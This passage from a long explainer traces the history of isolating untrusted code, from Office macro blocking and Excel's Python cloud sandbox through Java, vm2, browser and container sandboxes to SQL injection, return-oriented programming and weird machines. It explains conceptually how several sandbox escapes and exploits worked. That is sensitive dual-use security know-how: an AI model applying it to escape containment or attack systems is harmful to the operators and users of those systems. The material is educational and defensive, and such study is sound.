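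The stronger reason is that many businesses depended on macros. SC Media's *Blocking Microsoft Office macros for security could make more work* describes small community banks that practically run on Excel. Financial firms use macros to calculate loan interest, prepare budgets and build financial models. An accountant told SC Media that a macro could insert a pool of assets into a model and save someone from copying and pasting a row 1,000 times. Michael Tal of Votiro, which sells security services to these firms, warned that the block could cause a "massive hindrance" to productivity. In June 2022, *The issue with blocking internet macros by default in Office!* (akountourides, 2022) described a software business owner's concern about the effect on clients.

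After these complaints, Microsoft withdrew the change from the main release of Office in July 2022 "based on feedback", as Dark Reading's *Microsoft Reverses Course on Blocking Office Macros by Default* reports. Two days later it called the withdrawal temporary, and it resumed the rollout on 27 July. Some business versions did not receive the block until January 2023, and it applies only to Office on Windows.

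The complaints are a good reason to keep macros available, but a weaker reason to run macros from strangers by default. Most of the banks' macros presumably came from colleagues or known suppliers, whose files an administrator could exempt. But exemptions take work, and if Microsoft changed the default, its paying customers would notice the extra work immediately. The victims of macro attacks were spread across many organisations and had no comparable way to press for a change.

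### What attackers did next

Attackers began to move away from macros before the block reached most users. Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* reports that between October 2021 and June 2022, the use of macro-enabled attachments in malicious email campaigns fell by about 66%, while the number of campaigns using container files or Windows shortcuts rose by nearly 175%. The use of shortcut files rose by 1,675%, probably from a small base.

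A container file, such as a ZIP archive or a disk image, holds other files. Windows labelled the downloaded container but did not always label the document inside, in which case the block did not apply. A container could also hold an ordinary program, which needed no macro. Attackers could also use a Windows shortcut to start a program when the user clicked it. In each case, the program ran with the user's authority.

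Proofpoint plausibly attributes the shift to Microsoft's announcements, but its figures can't separate the effect of blocking VBA macros from the effect of disabling Excel 4.0 macros. The figures count campaigns rather than infected computers, and a single large criminal group can noticeably change the totals. For example, the use of Excel 4.0 macros surged in March 2022, probably because the group behind the Emotet malware was unusually active.

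The decline in macro use seems to have lasted. Proofpoint's *The Human Factor 2023* (2023) says macro use "collapsed" after the controls came in. It is much harder to determine whether fewer people became victims. Check Point Research had hoped the extra cost of bypassing the block would drive some low-skilled criminals out of business. According to BetaNews' *Malicious URLs overtake attachments as top email threat*, Proofpoint later found that attackers preferred links over attachments and concentrated on stealing passwords. A fake login page can steal a password without running any program on the victim's computer.

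### LAMBDA and Python in Excel

Microsoft also added general computation to Excel formulas, with far less risk than macros had brought. Until December 2020, users couldn't define new functions in Excel's formula language. Microsoft Research describes how the new LAMBDA function changed this by letting users define functions, including ones that call themselves. For example, a function can reverse a word by taking off the first letter, calling itself to reverse the rest, and putting the first letter at the end. It stops when no letters remain. Formulas previously couldn't do this in general, and adding functions that call themselves makes the language Turing-complete.

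Someone had already built a Turing machine in Excel without LAMBDA, but it used a new row for each step, so the number of rows limited how long it could run. LAMBDA removes that limit in principle, although the first release had other restrictions.

LAMBDA gave formulas no new authority. A recursive formula still returns values to a worksheet and, unlike a macro, can't delete a file or send mail. A badly written one may give a wrong answer or stall the workbook. Formulas from strangers aren't completely harmless, though, because a LAMBDA formula can use some functions Excel already had for fetching data from outside the workbook.

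Microsoft introduced Python in Excel in 2023. It needed stronger limits because ordinary Python programs can read files and use the network. In a discussion quoted in PyCoder's Weekly's *Microsoft To Excel Users*, the Excel team explained that running Python securely on a user's own machine is difficult, so Excel treats all Python in a workbook as untrusted and sends it to Microsoft's cloud.

There the Python code runs in an isolated container, here meaning an enclosure for programs, not a packed file. Microsoft's *Data security and Python in Excel* says that the code has no access to the network or to the user's computer or account. It can read only the cells and data connections that the formula refers to and return only values or images, so it can't insert a macro into the workbook. It may write files and run system commands inside the container, which Microsoft destroys after use. Excel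 won't run Python formulas in a workbook from the internet while the workbook is in Protected View. Once the user leaves Protected View, Excel shows no further security warning about Python by default, because the design relies on the container to limit any damage.

NetSPI's *A First Look at Python in Excel* found that when Microsoft released a preview, code inside the container could still send the contents of a cell to an outside server. The testers also found that a program stopped after about 30 seconds, apparently because of a time limit. Such a limit would help with a concern in ITPro's *Could Python in Excel be a boon for cryptocurrency miners?*, that people might misuse the computing power.

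| | Office macro | LAMBDA formula | Python in Excel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the language Turing-complete? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Where does it run? | On the user's computer | In Excel's formula calculator | In an isolated cloud container |
| What can it read? | Almost anything the user can | Cells, and outside data that formulas could already fetch | Cells and data connections that the formula refers to |
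| What can it change? | Files, settings and other programs, including mail | Values in the worksheet | Temporary files in the container, and a value or image in the worksheet |
| What is the main danger? | An attacker takes over the user's account | Wrong results or a stalled workbook | Data leaks from the container |

Python in Excel therefore can't replace every macro. A bank can use it to analyse a table of loans if the bank is willing to send the data to Microsoft's cloud. But it can't save a workbook under a new name or email a report to a client, and businesses that use macros for such tasks still have to decide whose macros to trust.

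## Sandboxes for downloaded code, 1993–2025

An office can decide whose macros to trust, but a web browser runs programs from almost every page its user opens, and nobody vets their authors first. Database servers load extensions from outside firms, and cloud companies run whatever programs their customers upload. Because these systems have to run strangers' programs, their designers needed a sandbox, an environment where a program can compute freely but can reach anything outside only through controlled interfaces.

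### Software fault isolation

Operating systems already ran each program in a process whose memory other processes couldn't access, but calls between processes were slow. In *Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation* (1993), Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues measured about 205 microseconds for a round trip between two processes on a DECstation workstation, against 0.1 microseconds for an ordinary call within one program. At that speed, a database that called an outside firm's code 100,000 times to answer one query would spend about 20 seconds just passing calls between processes.

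Their alternative keeps the untrusted module in the same process as the host program but alters the module's machine code so that it can't write or jump outside its own area of memory. The method depends on dividing memory into segments, each made up of addresses that begin with the same bits.

Suppose the module's data segment holds every address that begins with the byte 0x2A. (The prefix 0x marks hexadecimal, in which each digit stands for four bits.) The module is about to write to 0x7F3A1234, which belongs to the host program. Two extra instructions run just before the write:

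1. The first keeps the low 24 bits of the address and clears the top byte, which gives 0x003A1234.
2. The second fills in the segment byte 0x2A, which gives 0x2A3A1234.

The write therefore lands at 0x2A3A1234, inside the module's own segment. The two instructions leave an address unchanged if it was already in the segment. They don't detect bad addresses, so a faulty module damages its own data and keeps running. Wahbe and colleagues also built a slower version that compares the segment byte and stops the module if the byte is wrong, which helps a programmer find the fault.

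A hostile module might jump straight to the write and skip the two instructions. To guard against this, the write always takes its address from a reserved register, a storage slot in the processor that only the inserted instructions may change. Wherever the module jumps, that register already holds an address in the right segment.

The host doesn't have to trust the compiler that inserted these instructions. Before the module runs, a verifier reads its machine code and rejects it if any write or jump could use an unmasked address. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out this check, because the verifier examines only the form of the instructions. As a result, it also rejects unmasked writes that would have been harmless. To use files and other resources, the module has to call trusted code that acts as a reference monitor. The host can set a timer to interrupt an endless loop.

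Masking writes and jumps slowed the test programs by an average of 4.3% on each of two kinds of processor. The worst slowdown was about 13%, and a few programs ran slightly faster, which the researchers attributed to chance in how the altered code fitted the processor's cache. Checking reads as well raised the average slowdown to 21.8% on one machine and 17.6% on the other.

The lower-overhead version therefore protects the host's data from damage but leaves all of it readable. This leaves Lampson's confinement problem, because a module could find a password elsewhere in the process, and only the controls on its outgoing calls would stop the module from leaking it.

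A call into the module took about 1.1 microseconds. In the POSTGRES database, isolating user-supplied code for handling polygons added between 1.7% and 5.7% to the running time of four test queries. Using the slow round trip above, Wahbe and colleagues estimated that separate processes would have added 19% to 39%, but they acknowledged that some operating systems of the time had much faster round trips.

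The original method worked only on processors whose instructions all have the same length. Instructions on the x86 processors in most PCs vary in length, so a jump into the middle of one can make the processor run a different instruction that the verifier never examined. McCamant and Morrisett solved this in *Evaluating SFI for a CISC Architecture* (2006) by dividing the code into fixed-size blocks and forcing every jump to land at the start of a block.

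In *Omniware*, Lucco, Sharp and Wahbe applied fault isolation to programs that browsers download. The method is still in use. In *Lightweight Fault Isolation*, Yedidia adapts it to the ARM64 processors now common in phones and cloud servers.

### Java's layers of checks

Java, which Sun Microsystems released in the mid-1990s, let web pages include small programs called applets and relied on the language's own rules to contain them. A compiler turns a Java program into bytecode, instructions for an imaginary machine, and the Java runtime on the user's computer runs the bytecode.

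The first check is the bytecode verifier, which examines code without running it and rejects code that uses operations on the wrong kinds of data. Otherwise, an applet could treat a number such as 20,000 as the address of an object and so reach any part of memory. To be safe, the verifier also rejects some harmless code that it can't verify.

Class loaders fetch each class, Java's unit of code, and give it permissions based on where it came from. Java's own library gets every permission, while an applet gets very few. The loaders also block applets from accessing sensitive internal parts of the library.

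The Security Manager is Java's reference monitor, and the library consults it before doing anything sensitive. To decide, it uses stack inspection, which looks back through the chain of code that led to the request. Mullan and Buckley (2024), in *JEP 486*, a proposal to change Java, give the example of date routines that have to read a file of time zones. Suppose an applet asks these routines for the time in Tokyo:

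1. The applet calls the date code, which calls the code that reads files.
2. The file code asks the Security Manager whether it may go ahead.
3. The Security Manager checks each caller in turn. The file code and the date code have permission to read files but the applet doesn't, so it refuses.
4. To make the request work, the author of the date code marks this one read as safe for anyone to trigger. The Security Manager then stops looking when it reaches the date code, and allows the read.

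By default, stack inspection guards against confused deputies such as Tymshare's compiler, because the check would have included the user who made the request. But each exception is safe only if a library programmer has correctly judged that nobody can abuse it.

### A decade of Java exploits

Criminals got through these layers often. Fraunhofer IEM, a German research institute, describes Java as their number one route of attack in 2013 and 2014. Holzinger, Triller and colleagues, in *An In-Depth Study of More Than Ten Years of Java Exploitation* (2016), collected 87 published exploits, removed duplicates and those they couldn't get to work, and cut the rest down to their essential steps. Of the 61 that remained, 56 bypassed the sandbox completely. Most combined several weaknesses:

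| What the exploit made use of | Exploits, out of 61 |
|---|---|
| Internal library classes that applets should never reach | 32 |
| A way to load classes that should be off limits | 31 |
| A way to give the attacker's own class full permissions | 31 |
| Features for inspecting code, which exposed hidden methods and data | 28 |
| Trusted code acting as a confused deputy | 22 |
| Library methods whose behaviour depends on who called them last | 22 |
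| Method handles, a newer way to refer to a piece of code | 21 |
| Errors in rebuilding stored objects, or confusion about an object's type | 9 |
| Attacker's code running with the library's full authority | 7 |

The confused deputy problem returned because some library methods checked only their immediate caller, not the whole call chain, when deciding what to allow. An applet that called such a method directly was refused, but if it got a trusted class to make the call, the method allowed it. The programmer of the trusted class often didn't know that the class could be used this way. Holzinger and colleagues calculate that replacing these methods would have stopped 22 of the 61 exploits.

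A single gap was often enough to escape the sandbox because the Security Manager was an object in the same runtime as the applet. Code that could change one hidden field could remove the Security Manager and turn off every check. Ghostscript's old safe mode had the same defect.

Java put no permission check on the use of its internal classes, so any code that obtained one could use it, much as with a capability. Holzinger and colleagues conclude that keeping such classes out of reach is very hard to get right, and would prefer ordinary permission checks. Their evidence may reflect the difficulty of adding this protection to an existing library more than a weakness of capabilities. The number of off-limits packages, or groups of classes, rose from four in the first release of Java 7 to 47 in a 2016 release of Java 8, and nobody had designed the library from the start to keep powerful objects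 from reaching untrusted code.

Of the 87 exploits, 52 came from one research company, so the counts show where researchers found holes but are a poor measure of how often criminals used each one. The study does show that some repairs were narrow. One exploit for a 2013 flaw still worked, after minor changes, on a version of Java released years later.

### Why Java's maintainers gave up

OpenJDK, the open-source project that develops Java, announced in *JEP 411* (2021) that it would eventually remove the Security Manager. Java 24, released in March 2025, permanently disabled it, so a program that tries to turn it on fails with an error.

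Applets, the main reason for the Security Manager, had already disappeared. In 2018, Oracle removed the browser plug-in that ran them. But the Security Manager still took a lot of work to maintain. More than 1,000 library methods had to check permissions, and more than 1,200 had to use their own permissions regardless of their callers', as the date code does. Programmers had to review every change to these methods with hostile callers in mind. Complete mediation had been manageable when Java began, with eight packages in its library.

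Few people benefited from this work. The Security Manager was off by default for programs started from the command line, and a developer who wanted to restrict only one thing, such as which files a program could read, also had to list every other permission the program needed. Mullan and Buckley say that few applications enabled it, and that most of those granted every permission to all their code.

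OpenJDK adds that it couldn't address 19 of the 25 kinds of software weakness on a 2020 industry list of the most dangerous. Many of those involve hostile data, which can cause a program to misuse permissions it legitimately holds.

The maintainers rely largely on their own experience and on how few people responded to their warnings. Low use means that few people were getting any protection. It doesn't prove that nobody needed it, because the maintainers also describe the protection as too complicated for most developers. Mullan and Buckley recommend running the whole Java process in an operating-system sandbox. This doesn't protect trusted code from an untrusted plug-in in the same process, and the maintainers don't offer a replacement for that use.

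### Sandboxes inside Python and JavaScript

Volunteers tried to build similar sandboxes for other languages, with less control over the runtime than Sun had. In *The pysandbox project is broken*, Stinner (2013) explains why he abandoned pysandbox, his Python sandbox, after three years. It ran untrusted code in the ordinary Python interpreter but hid dangerous functions from that code.

Python is hard to sandbox because its programs can examine almost everything about themselves while they run. In late 2013, a security challenge produced two sandbox escapes in less than a day. In one, the attacker had Python compile a file that wasn't a Python program. Python reported a syntax error and printed the offending line, so the attacker could read files line by line without opening them. In the other, the attacker used the record that Python keeps for tracing an error to reach the trusted part of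 the program.

Stinner could block each route, but every block also restricted honest programmers. By the end, they couldn't even delete an entry from a dictionary, one of Python's basic data structures. He had also removed the time limit, because it couldn't interrupt long calculations in the parts of Python written in C.

Stinner's main argument was that too much code had to be correct. Two core directories of the interpreter contained more than 126,000 lines of C, and a bug in any of them might let code escape the sandbox. Hiding functions barely reduced that number. D'Aprano (2016), in *Challenge*, quotes a later message in which Stinner points out that text strings alone depend on about 20,000 lines. Stinner advised putting the whole process in an external sandbox, as the Java maintainers would a decade later.

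The JavaScript library vm2 runs untrusted code inside Node.js, a program that executes JavaScript outside the browser. It wraps every object that passes between the untrusted code and its host in a proxy, which intercepts each use of the object. This design is attractive because both sides can exchange objects and call each other quickly. But JavaScript objects lead to other objects, such as the functions that created them, and an attacker needs only one path that avoids the proxies.

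Patrik Simek, who created vm2, discontinued it in July 2023 after nine years. He wrote that its developers faced "an escape so complicated that fixing it seems impossible", and that other recent reports had convinced him the project wasn't viable in the long term. In its *Warning*, the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium urged users to stop running vm2 in production.

The project came back in late 2025, and more escapes followed:

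- In January 2026, researchers disclosed that attackers could get round the filtering of promises, the objects JavaScript uses for results that arrive later, as heise online's *JavaScript Sandbox vm2* reports.
- OSV's *CVE-2026-26956* describes another escape that year, which used WebAssembly and affected only version 25 of Node.js.
- GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Vm2 package* lists a way past the time limit. The limit covers a single call, and JavaScript can schedule clean-up code to run after that call has finished.

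The CyberSec Guru's *Security Alert*, from a small security site, counts eleven distinct escape techniques in one batch of reports.

The maintainers of vm2 now warn in its documentation that people will probably discover new escapes, and they recommend stronger isolation for code from complete strangers. They still consider the library reasonable for plug-ins by vetted authors, if other defences surround it. Many projects evidently accept the risk or don't know about it. Socket's *vm2* page showed about 1.2 million downloads a week in mid-2026, although automated systems that download the same package repeatedly inflate such figures.

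### Browsers: origins, processes and WebAssembly

Browsers had to run JavaScript from many sites at once, often while the user was logged in to several of them. Their oldest rule, the same-origin policy, dates from the mid-1990s. An origin is the combination of protocol, host name and port number in a web address. A script from one origin generally can't read data that belongs to another, so a page on a games site can't read the user's messages in a webmail tab.

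The same-origin policy restricts what a page can read from other sites more than what it can send to them. A games page can make the browser send a request to a bank, and for years browsers routinely attached the user's login cookie to such requests. The page couldn't read the bank's reply, but a request to transfer money could still succeed. This made the browser a confused deputy, and banks had to check for themselves that a request came from one of their own pages.

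For a long time, the browser enforced the policy inside one large process. An attacker who exploited a memory error in the code that displays pages gained all the browser's authority, including access to the user's files. Google's Chrome, released in 2008, moved page display and JavaScript into separate processes with very little authority. These processes must request files and network access from a central browser process, which can refuse. An attacker then needs a second flaw to reach the user's files. But pages from different sites could still share a process, and an attacker who took it over could read data from all of them.

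Google also wanted web pages to run compiled programs at close to full speed. Around the same time, it introduced Native Client, which brought fault isolation to the browser. A validator checked a downloaded program's machine code before running it. On older 32-bit PCs, Native Client confined the program using the processor's memory segments. Later versions for 64-bit PCs and ARM processors used masking, and slowed programs by an average of less than 7% on 64-bit PCs and less than 5% on ARM.

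Native Client contained programs well, but its original form required different code for each kind of processor, and other browser makers never adopted it. In 2017, Google announced that it would retire Native Client in favour of WebAssembly, which the four major browser makers had developed together.

WebAssembly is a compact instruction format that the browser translates into machine code. Each program, called a module, has its own block of memory and refers to it by addresses that start from zero. *Segue & ColorGuard*, by Narayan, Garfinkel and colleagues, describes WebAssembly's sandboxing as a form of software fault isolation. The runtime adds a base address to every read and write, and it surrounds the module's memory with guard regions, which are empty stretches of address space.

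If the runtime places a module's memory at location 50 billion and the module reads its address 1,000, the processor reads location 50,000,001,000. The module can't reach anything below the start of its memory, since its addresses can't be negative. If it uses an address beyond the end of its memory, the access falls in a guard region, and the processor raises an error that stops the module.

The 1993 mask would have silently redirected the same faulty access. Guard regions also confine reads without the extra check on each one that had been the main source of slowdown. They use a lot of address space, but 64-bit processors have plenty.

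A module can access things outside itself only through its imports, which are functions that the host chooses to supply, such as one that draws on the screen. Without imports, it can run any calculation but can't open a file, use the network or read the clock. Imports resemble capabilities in this respect, and a host can give each module a different set.

WebAssembly can safely share a process with its host, while vm2 couldn't, because they exchange different kinds of data with the host. A basic WebAssembly module exchanges numbers and bytes, which contain no references to other objects. vm2 exchanges live JavaScript objects, each connected to many others.

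WebAssembly's isolation still depends on the software that translates modules into machine code, and a mistake in that software can let a module escape the sandbox. WebAssembly also doesn't protect a module from its own bugs. If someone compiles a C program with a memory error into WebAssembly, an attacker can often exploit the error within the module's own memory and then use the module's imports. If those imports include a function for deleting files, the module can become a confused deputy, just as any other program can.

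### Spectre and site isolation

In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of attacks that can work even when the sandbox's code has no mistakes. To save time, processors predict which branch a program will take and start executing it early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results.

A program may check that item *n* is within a list before reading it. The processor may predict that the check will succeed and read the item before the check finishes. If *n* is too large, the processor reads memory that belongs to someone else, then discards the value when the check fails. But the steps it ran early can leave a trace in the cache, a small store of recently used data. A hostile program can infer the value by timing later reads.

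The cache has become a covert channel of the kind Lampson described, but here the program can also read secrets that every check forbids it to access. The researchers showed that JavaScript could use this method to read other memory in its browser process. The Security Manager checks only what a program officially does, so OpenJDK lists such attacks among the things it can't prevent.

Browser makers first made the attack harder by reducing the precision of the clocks available to scripts and temporarily turning off shared memory, which scripts could use to build a better clock. As with Lampson's noisy channels, these changes only slow the leak. Some browsers also began to mask list positions, much as Wahbe and colleagues had masked addresses. A mask still works during a wrong guess because it is arithmetic, which the processor can do without guessing the result. But programmers would have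 to find every place that needs a mask.

The more lasting answer was to assume that a script can read everything in its own process, and to keep valuable data out of it. Site isolation does this by running content from different sites in different processes, even when an advertisement from one site appears inside a page from another. Chrome turned it on for nearly all desktop users in 2018, and Firefox introduced it in 2021. Google estimated that it used about 10–13% more memory.

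The protection isn't perfect. A "site" is broader than an origin, so mail.example.com and shop.example.com may share a process. The protection also relies on the processor and operating system to prevent leaks between processes, and some variants of Spectre can cause such leaks.

### Containers, gVisor and small virtual machines

Python, Java and browser developers had all come to depend on the operating system for isolation. The operating system's core, the kernel, controls files, the network and memory, and a process can use these only through system calls. Linux has more than 300 system calls, and a flaw in the kernel code behind any of them may let a hostile process take over the machine. The Linux kernel's source is tens of millions of lines long, although much of it supports devices that any one computer doesn't have.

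A system-call filter blocks some of the requests a process can make to the operating system. Linux added a strict filter called seccomp in 2005, which allowed a process only four calls, enough to read and write files that were already open and to exit. Since 2012, developers can write their own filters in a small language without loops. A filter can check which call a process is making and the call's numeric arguments. It can't reliably check a file name, because the name is stored in the process's own memory and the process could change it after the check. Filters work best for blocking calls a program never needs.

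A container combines a system-call filter with other kernel features that give a group of processes its own view of the files, network and process list, and limit its memory and processor time. Docker made containers popular from 2013. Docker's default filter must work with almost any program, so it blocks only about 44 system calls. All containers on a machine share the same kernel, so a serious kernel flaw can let a program in one container reach all the others.

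Google released gVisor in 2018 to put another layer between programs and the host's kernel. It intercepts a program's system calls and handles them in a replacement kernel, called the Sentry, which runs as an ordinary process and uses only a few dozen of the host's system calls. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the Sentry gains control of a process with little authority and then needs another flaw to escape it. Programs that make many system calls run noticeably slower, and some programs don't work because the Sentry doesn't reproduce everything Linux does.

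A virtual machine gives the guest its own complete kernel and uses processor features to isolate it from the host. Traditional virtual machines imitate a whole computer, with many kinds of disks, screens and network cards, which takes a large body of trusted code. QEMU, a widely used program that does this, has more than a million lines.

Amazon built a much smaller virtual machine monitor, Firecracker, for its service that runs customers' code on demand, and released it in 2018. Firecracker has around 50,000 lines of code and imitates only a handful of devices. Amazon reported that a Firecracker machine could start in about an eighth of a second and needed less than 5 megabytes of memory beyond what the guest used.

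| | Where do the guest's system calls go? | Which trusted code must have no exploitable flaw? | What does it cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process with a strict filter | To the host's kernel, if the filter allows them | The kernel code behind the allowed calls | Somebody has to find out which calls the program needs |
| Container | To the host's kernel, for most calls | Most of the kernel code that an ordinary program can reach | Very little |
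| gVisor | To the Sentry | The kernel code behind a few dozen calls, once an attacker controls the Sentry | Slower system calls, and some programs fail |
| Firecracker | To the guest's own kernel | Firecracker, and the part of the host's kernel that runs virtual machines | Memory and start-up time for a second kernel |

The documentation for vm2 groups containers, gVisor and Firecracker together as slow but robust alternatives. That is fair as a comparison with vm2, but the three differ greatly in how much of the host's kernel a hostile guest can attack. Line counts are only a rough guide to security, because a small program can contain a fatal error, and heavily tested code may be safer than new code a tenth of its size.

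None of these barriers helps if the operator gives the guest too much authority. Some operators give a container access to Docker's control connection, for example so that a monitoring tool can list the other containers. Any program with this access can ask Docker to start a new container with the host's entire disk attached. A hostile program inside the monitoring container could then read every file on the machine without exploiting a kernel flaw.

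## Data that computes: injection and weird machines, 1998–2021

Attackers have repeatedly made search boxes, logging tools and image decoders carry out computations nobody planned, by sending them what looks like ordinary data. Unlike browser designers, the designers of such software usually assume that they aren't running strangers' programs.

### SQL injection

Most websites keep their data in a database and query it in SQL. The program behind a site often builds each query by joining pieces of text. To look up a customer, it might take a fixed piece that ends with an opening quotation mark, add whatever name the visitor typed, and close the quotation mark. This works for Smith but fails for O'Brien, because the apostrophe ends the quoted name early and the database tries to read "Brien" as SQL. O'Brien gets an error message, but an attacker can type valid SQL after the apostrophe, and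 the database runs it with the website's permissions.

People usually date public discussion of the problem to *NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities* (rain.forest.puppy, 1998), an article in the hacker magazine Phrack. *NT ODBC Remote Compromise* (Astley and Rain Forest Puppy, May 1999) described an especially bad case. Microsoft's Jet database engine, which ran Access databases, accepted text strings containing expressions in VBA, the Office macro language, and these expressions could run operating-system commands. Microsoft's web server sent its database requests from a powerful system account, so a visitor to a website could take over the machine.

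Astley and Rain Forest Puppy traced such interference to programs that don't correctly quote special characters in the data they put into a query. Aithal replied on the mailing list that carried their advisory with a hand-written quoting function, which he called "not elegant". Such a function has to cover every character that the database treats specially, and these characters vary between databases. Litchfield still called the flaw "all too common" in 2001, in *Web Application Disassembly with ODBC Error Messages*. The flaw let attackers get past login pages and read or change data.

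All injection attacks exploit a weak boundary between instructions and data, according to Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011), in *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory*. Programmers can escape special characters, track which text came from outside, or block text that looks malicious. The more reliable defence is to keep the user's text out of the instructions altogether, which is what a parameterised query does:

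1. The program sends the database a query with a placeholder where the name will go.
2. The database parses the query and fixes its structure.
3. The program supplies the visitor's text separately, as a value.
4. The database compares that value with the stored names and never parses it as SQL.

A search for O'Brien now returns his record. If an attacker types SQL, the database looks for a customer whose name is that text and finds none. The software doesn't have to judge whether the text is hostile, so Rice's theorem is no obstacle.

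Placeholders only work for values, so if visitors can choose which column to sort by, the program has to select the column name from a fixed list. Injection also becomes possible again if a procedure inside the database builds new SQL from the values it receives.

In 2005, Patterson had helped develop Dejector, a checker for applications that have to assemble queries from text. It starts with a set of queries known to be good, cuts the database's grammar down to the rules those queries need, and rejects any query that the smaller grammar can't produce. Sassaman and colleagues compare this with checkers that approximate SQL by a regular language, which can't match brackets when there is no limit on how deeply they nest. The designers of one such checker had reported that they didn't find this kind of nesting in practice, but Sassaman and colleagues found four examples in the grammar of PostgreSQL,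 a widely used database.

Other checkers parsed a slightly different version of SQL from the database they protected. An attacker could then write text that passed the checker but ended a quoted string early in the database. Dejector avoids this by using PostgreSQL's own grammar, so someone has to update it whenever PostgreSQL's parser changes.

SQL injection doesn't depend on SQL being Turing-complete. An injected query that lists every customer finishes quickly and still does serious damage. The website is a confused deputy, so least privilege limits the harm. For example, a search page can use a database account that can't change anything or read the password table.

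### Return-oriented programming

Attackers can also insert instructions by corrupting a program's memory. In a buffer overflow, a program copies more data into a block of memory than the block can hold, and the excess overwrites whatever is next to it. That may include a return address, the location where the processor continues when the current function ends. In early attacks, the incoming data contained machine code, and the altered address pointed to that code.

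By the mid-2000s, several operating systems could ensure that no area of memory was both writable and executable. An attacker could still put code into memory, but the processor would not run it. Attackers responded by calling functions already in memory, usually from the standard C library, which nearly every Unix program loads. This attack seemed much weaker, because it appeared to allow only one function call after another, without branches, and the library's maintainers could remove the most useful functions.

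Shacham (2007), in *The Geometry of Innocent Flesh on the Bone*, showed how to build attacks from fragments of existing code, often two or three instructions long, each ending in a return instruction. An attacker who controls the return addresses can make the processor run one fragment after another. Shacham found fragments that could together move data, do arithmetic, branch and call the operating system, which is enough for any computation. The attacker supplies only data, but that data is a program because it determines the order in which the fragments run.

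Many of these fragments were instructions that no compiler had put there. Shacham compared x86 machine code to English without spaces, where a reader who starts in the wrong place can find "head" in "the address". McCamant and Morrisett's fixed-size blocks stop a processor from starting in the middle of an instruction, but Shacham expected them only to hinder the attack, because enough intended fragments might remain.

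Shacham tested one version of one library and conjectured that any sufficiently large body of x86 code would contain enough fragments. Researchers later built a Turing-complete set of fragments on a very different kind of processor. Attackers often don't need a Turing-complete set, because a short chain of fragments can make some memory executable again, after which they can run ordinary machine code.

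### Weird machines

Dullien's *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (2017) gives a general account of what these attacks have in common. It starts with the machine the programmer meant to build. This intended machine has a finite number of states, as any real computer does, and each input moves it from one state to another. The programmer then writes a program that makes a general-purpose computer imitate the intended machine.

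The computer can be in far more states than the intended machine, and Dullien divides them into three groups:

- A sane state represents a state of the intended machine.
- A transitory state occurs partway through an intended step, and always leads to the end of that step, whatever input arrives.
- A weird state is any other state.

A programming mistake, a hardware fault or an error in copying the program can put the computer into a weird state. The program keeps running, and applies steps designed for sane states to one that makes no sense. Each further input triggers one of these steps, so the inputs act as instructions for a computer that nobody designed, which Dullien calls a weird machine. Its instructions are usually awkward to use, and an attacker has to discover what they do.

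Dullien defines exploitation as choosing a suitable sane state, moving the computer from there into a weird state, and programming the weird machine until it breaks a security rule. He prefers this definition to the common test of whether a flaw allows Turing-complete computation. Under his definition, a weird machine that can only print a password is dangerous, but the ability to calculate anything does not make a machine dangerous unless it can also break a security rule.

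It is hard to show that a flaw is harmless, because one has to prove that no program for an undocumented machine can break the rules. Dullien lists problems that many experts wrongly thought attackers couldn't use: flaws in the Sendmail mail program and the Apache web server, and random bit errors in memory chips.

### One server, two designs

Dullien also shows that such a proof is sometimes possible. He considers a small server that stores up to 5,000 secrets, each paired with a password. Anyone who sends a stored password receives the matching secret, and the server then deletes both. Passwords are 32-bit numbers, so an attacker who makes *n* guesses should have at most *n* chances in about 4.3 billion of getting someone else's secret.

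He gives the attacker the unrealistically strong power to pause the server at any moment and flip one bit of memory, except in the first seven cells, which stand for the processor's registers. He then writes two versions of the server.

The faster version uses linked lists. Each entry has three cells, which hold a password, a secret and the address of the next entry. The server searches the list by following these addresses. The attacker stores entries next to the defender's and flips a bit so that an address points one cell too far. The server then reads the attacker's secret as a password, the next address as a secret, and the defender's password as an address. When the attacker requests this false entry, the server deletes it, which overwrites the defender's password with a number the attacker can predict. The attacker sends that number and receives the defender's secret.

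The slower version keeps the pairs in fixed positions and searches all of them. It stores no addresses, so a flipped bit can change a password or a secret but can't make the server mistake one for the other. Dullien argues that an attacker who can't flip bits could do just as well by sending at most 10,000 extra messages. For example, instead of flipping a bit in a stored secret, an attacker who knows the password could retrieve the secret and store an altered one, while an attacker who doesn't know it would gain nothing from the flip. Even if all 10,000 messages were password guesses, they would add only about a 1 in 430,000 chance of guessing correctly.

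The slower version can still enter weird states, such as one in which two entries have the same password. But from there it can only reach similar states or return to a sane one, so its weird machine is too limited to help the attacker.

The proof allows only one flipped bit, and it relies on a list of possible effects that Dullien leaves readers to check against the code. The list seems to miss a case. When someone collects a secret, the code clears the password but leaves the secret in memory, so flipping a bit in the empty password cell would make that secret available again. This doesn't break Dullien's rule, because his defender never collects the secret, but it would matter to a real user.

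The attacker does not change the order in which the processor runs the program's instructions in either version. A defence called control-flow integrity checks that the processor jumps only to places the original program allows. It makes return-oriented programming harder, but it would not have stopped the attack on the linked lists. Dullien prefers defences that detect damaged memory and stop the program. If a defence blocks only one technique, an attacker can find another and reuse it.

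### Language-theoretic security

Sassaman, Patterson, Bratus and others focused on the inputs that lead software into weird states, rather than on memory. In *Beyond Planted Bugs in “Trusting Trust”* (2014), Bratus, Darley and colleagues argue that "every input is a program", because it drives the software that reads it through a series of states. Inputs range from very simple programs, such as a short word checked against a fixed pattern, to possibly powerful ones, such as a complicated document read by hastily written code.

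They propose treating a program's valid inputs as a language with a precise grammar. The parser, the code that reads the input, should act as a recogniser, accepting inputs that fit the grammar and rejecting all others, and should check the whole input before any other code acts on it. Designers should choose the weakest grammar that serves the purpose, and all programs that read the same format should interpret it identically.

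The Heartbleed flaw in encryption software shows why a program should check a whole message before acting on any of it. Farrow (2020) recalls in *Interview with Sergey Bratus* that a message could contain two different lengths, and that the software checked one but used the other. A sender could claim that a short message was long, and the software would reply with extra data from its own memory. A recogniser would have rejected the message because its lengths didn't match.

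But formats with length fields are a difficulty for the programme, which recommends regular or deterministic context-free formats. Sassaman and colleagues classify formats with length fields as at least context-sensitive, a more complex class, and say that they include most network protocols and many file formats. Much of the existing internet therefore falls outside the recommendation. A checker for a context-sensitive format can still be guaranteed to finish, but designers lose any general method of showing that two parsers agree.

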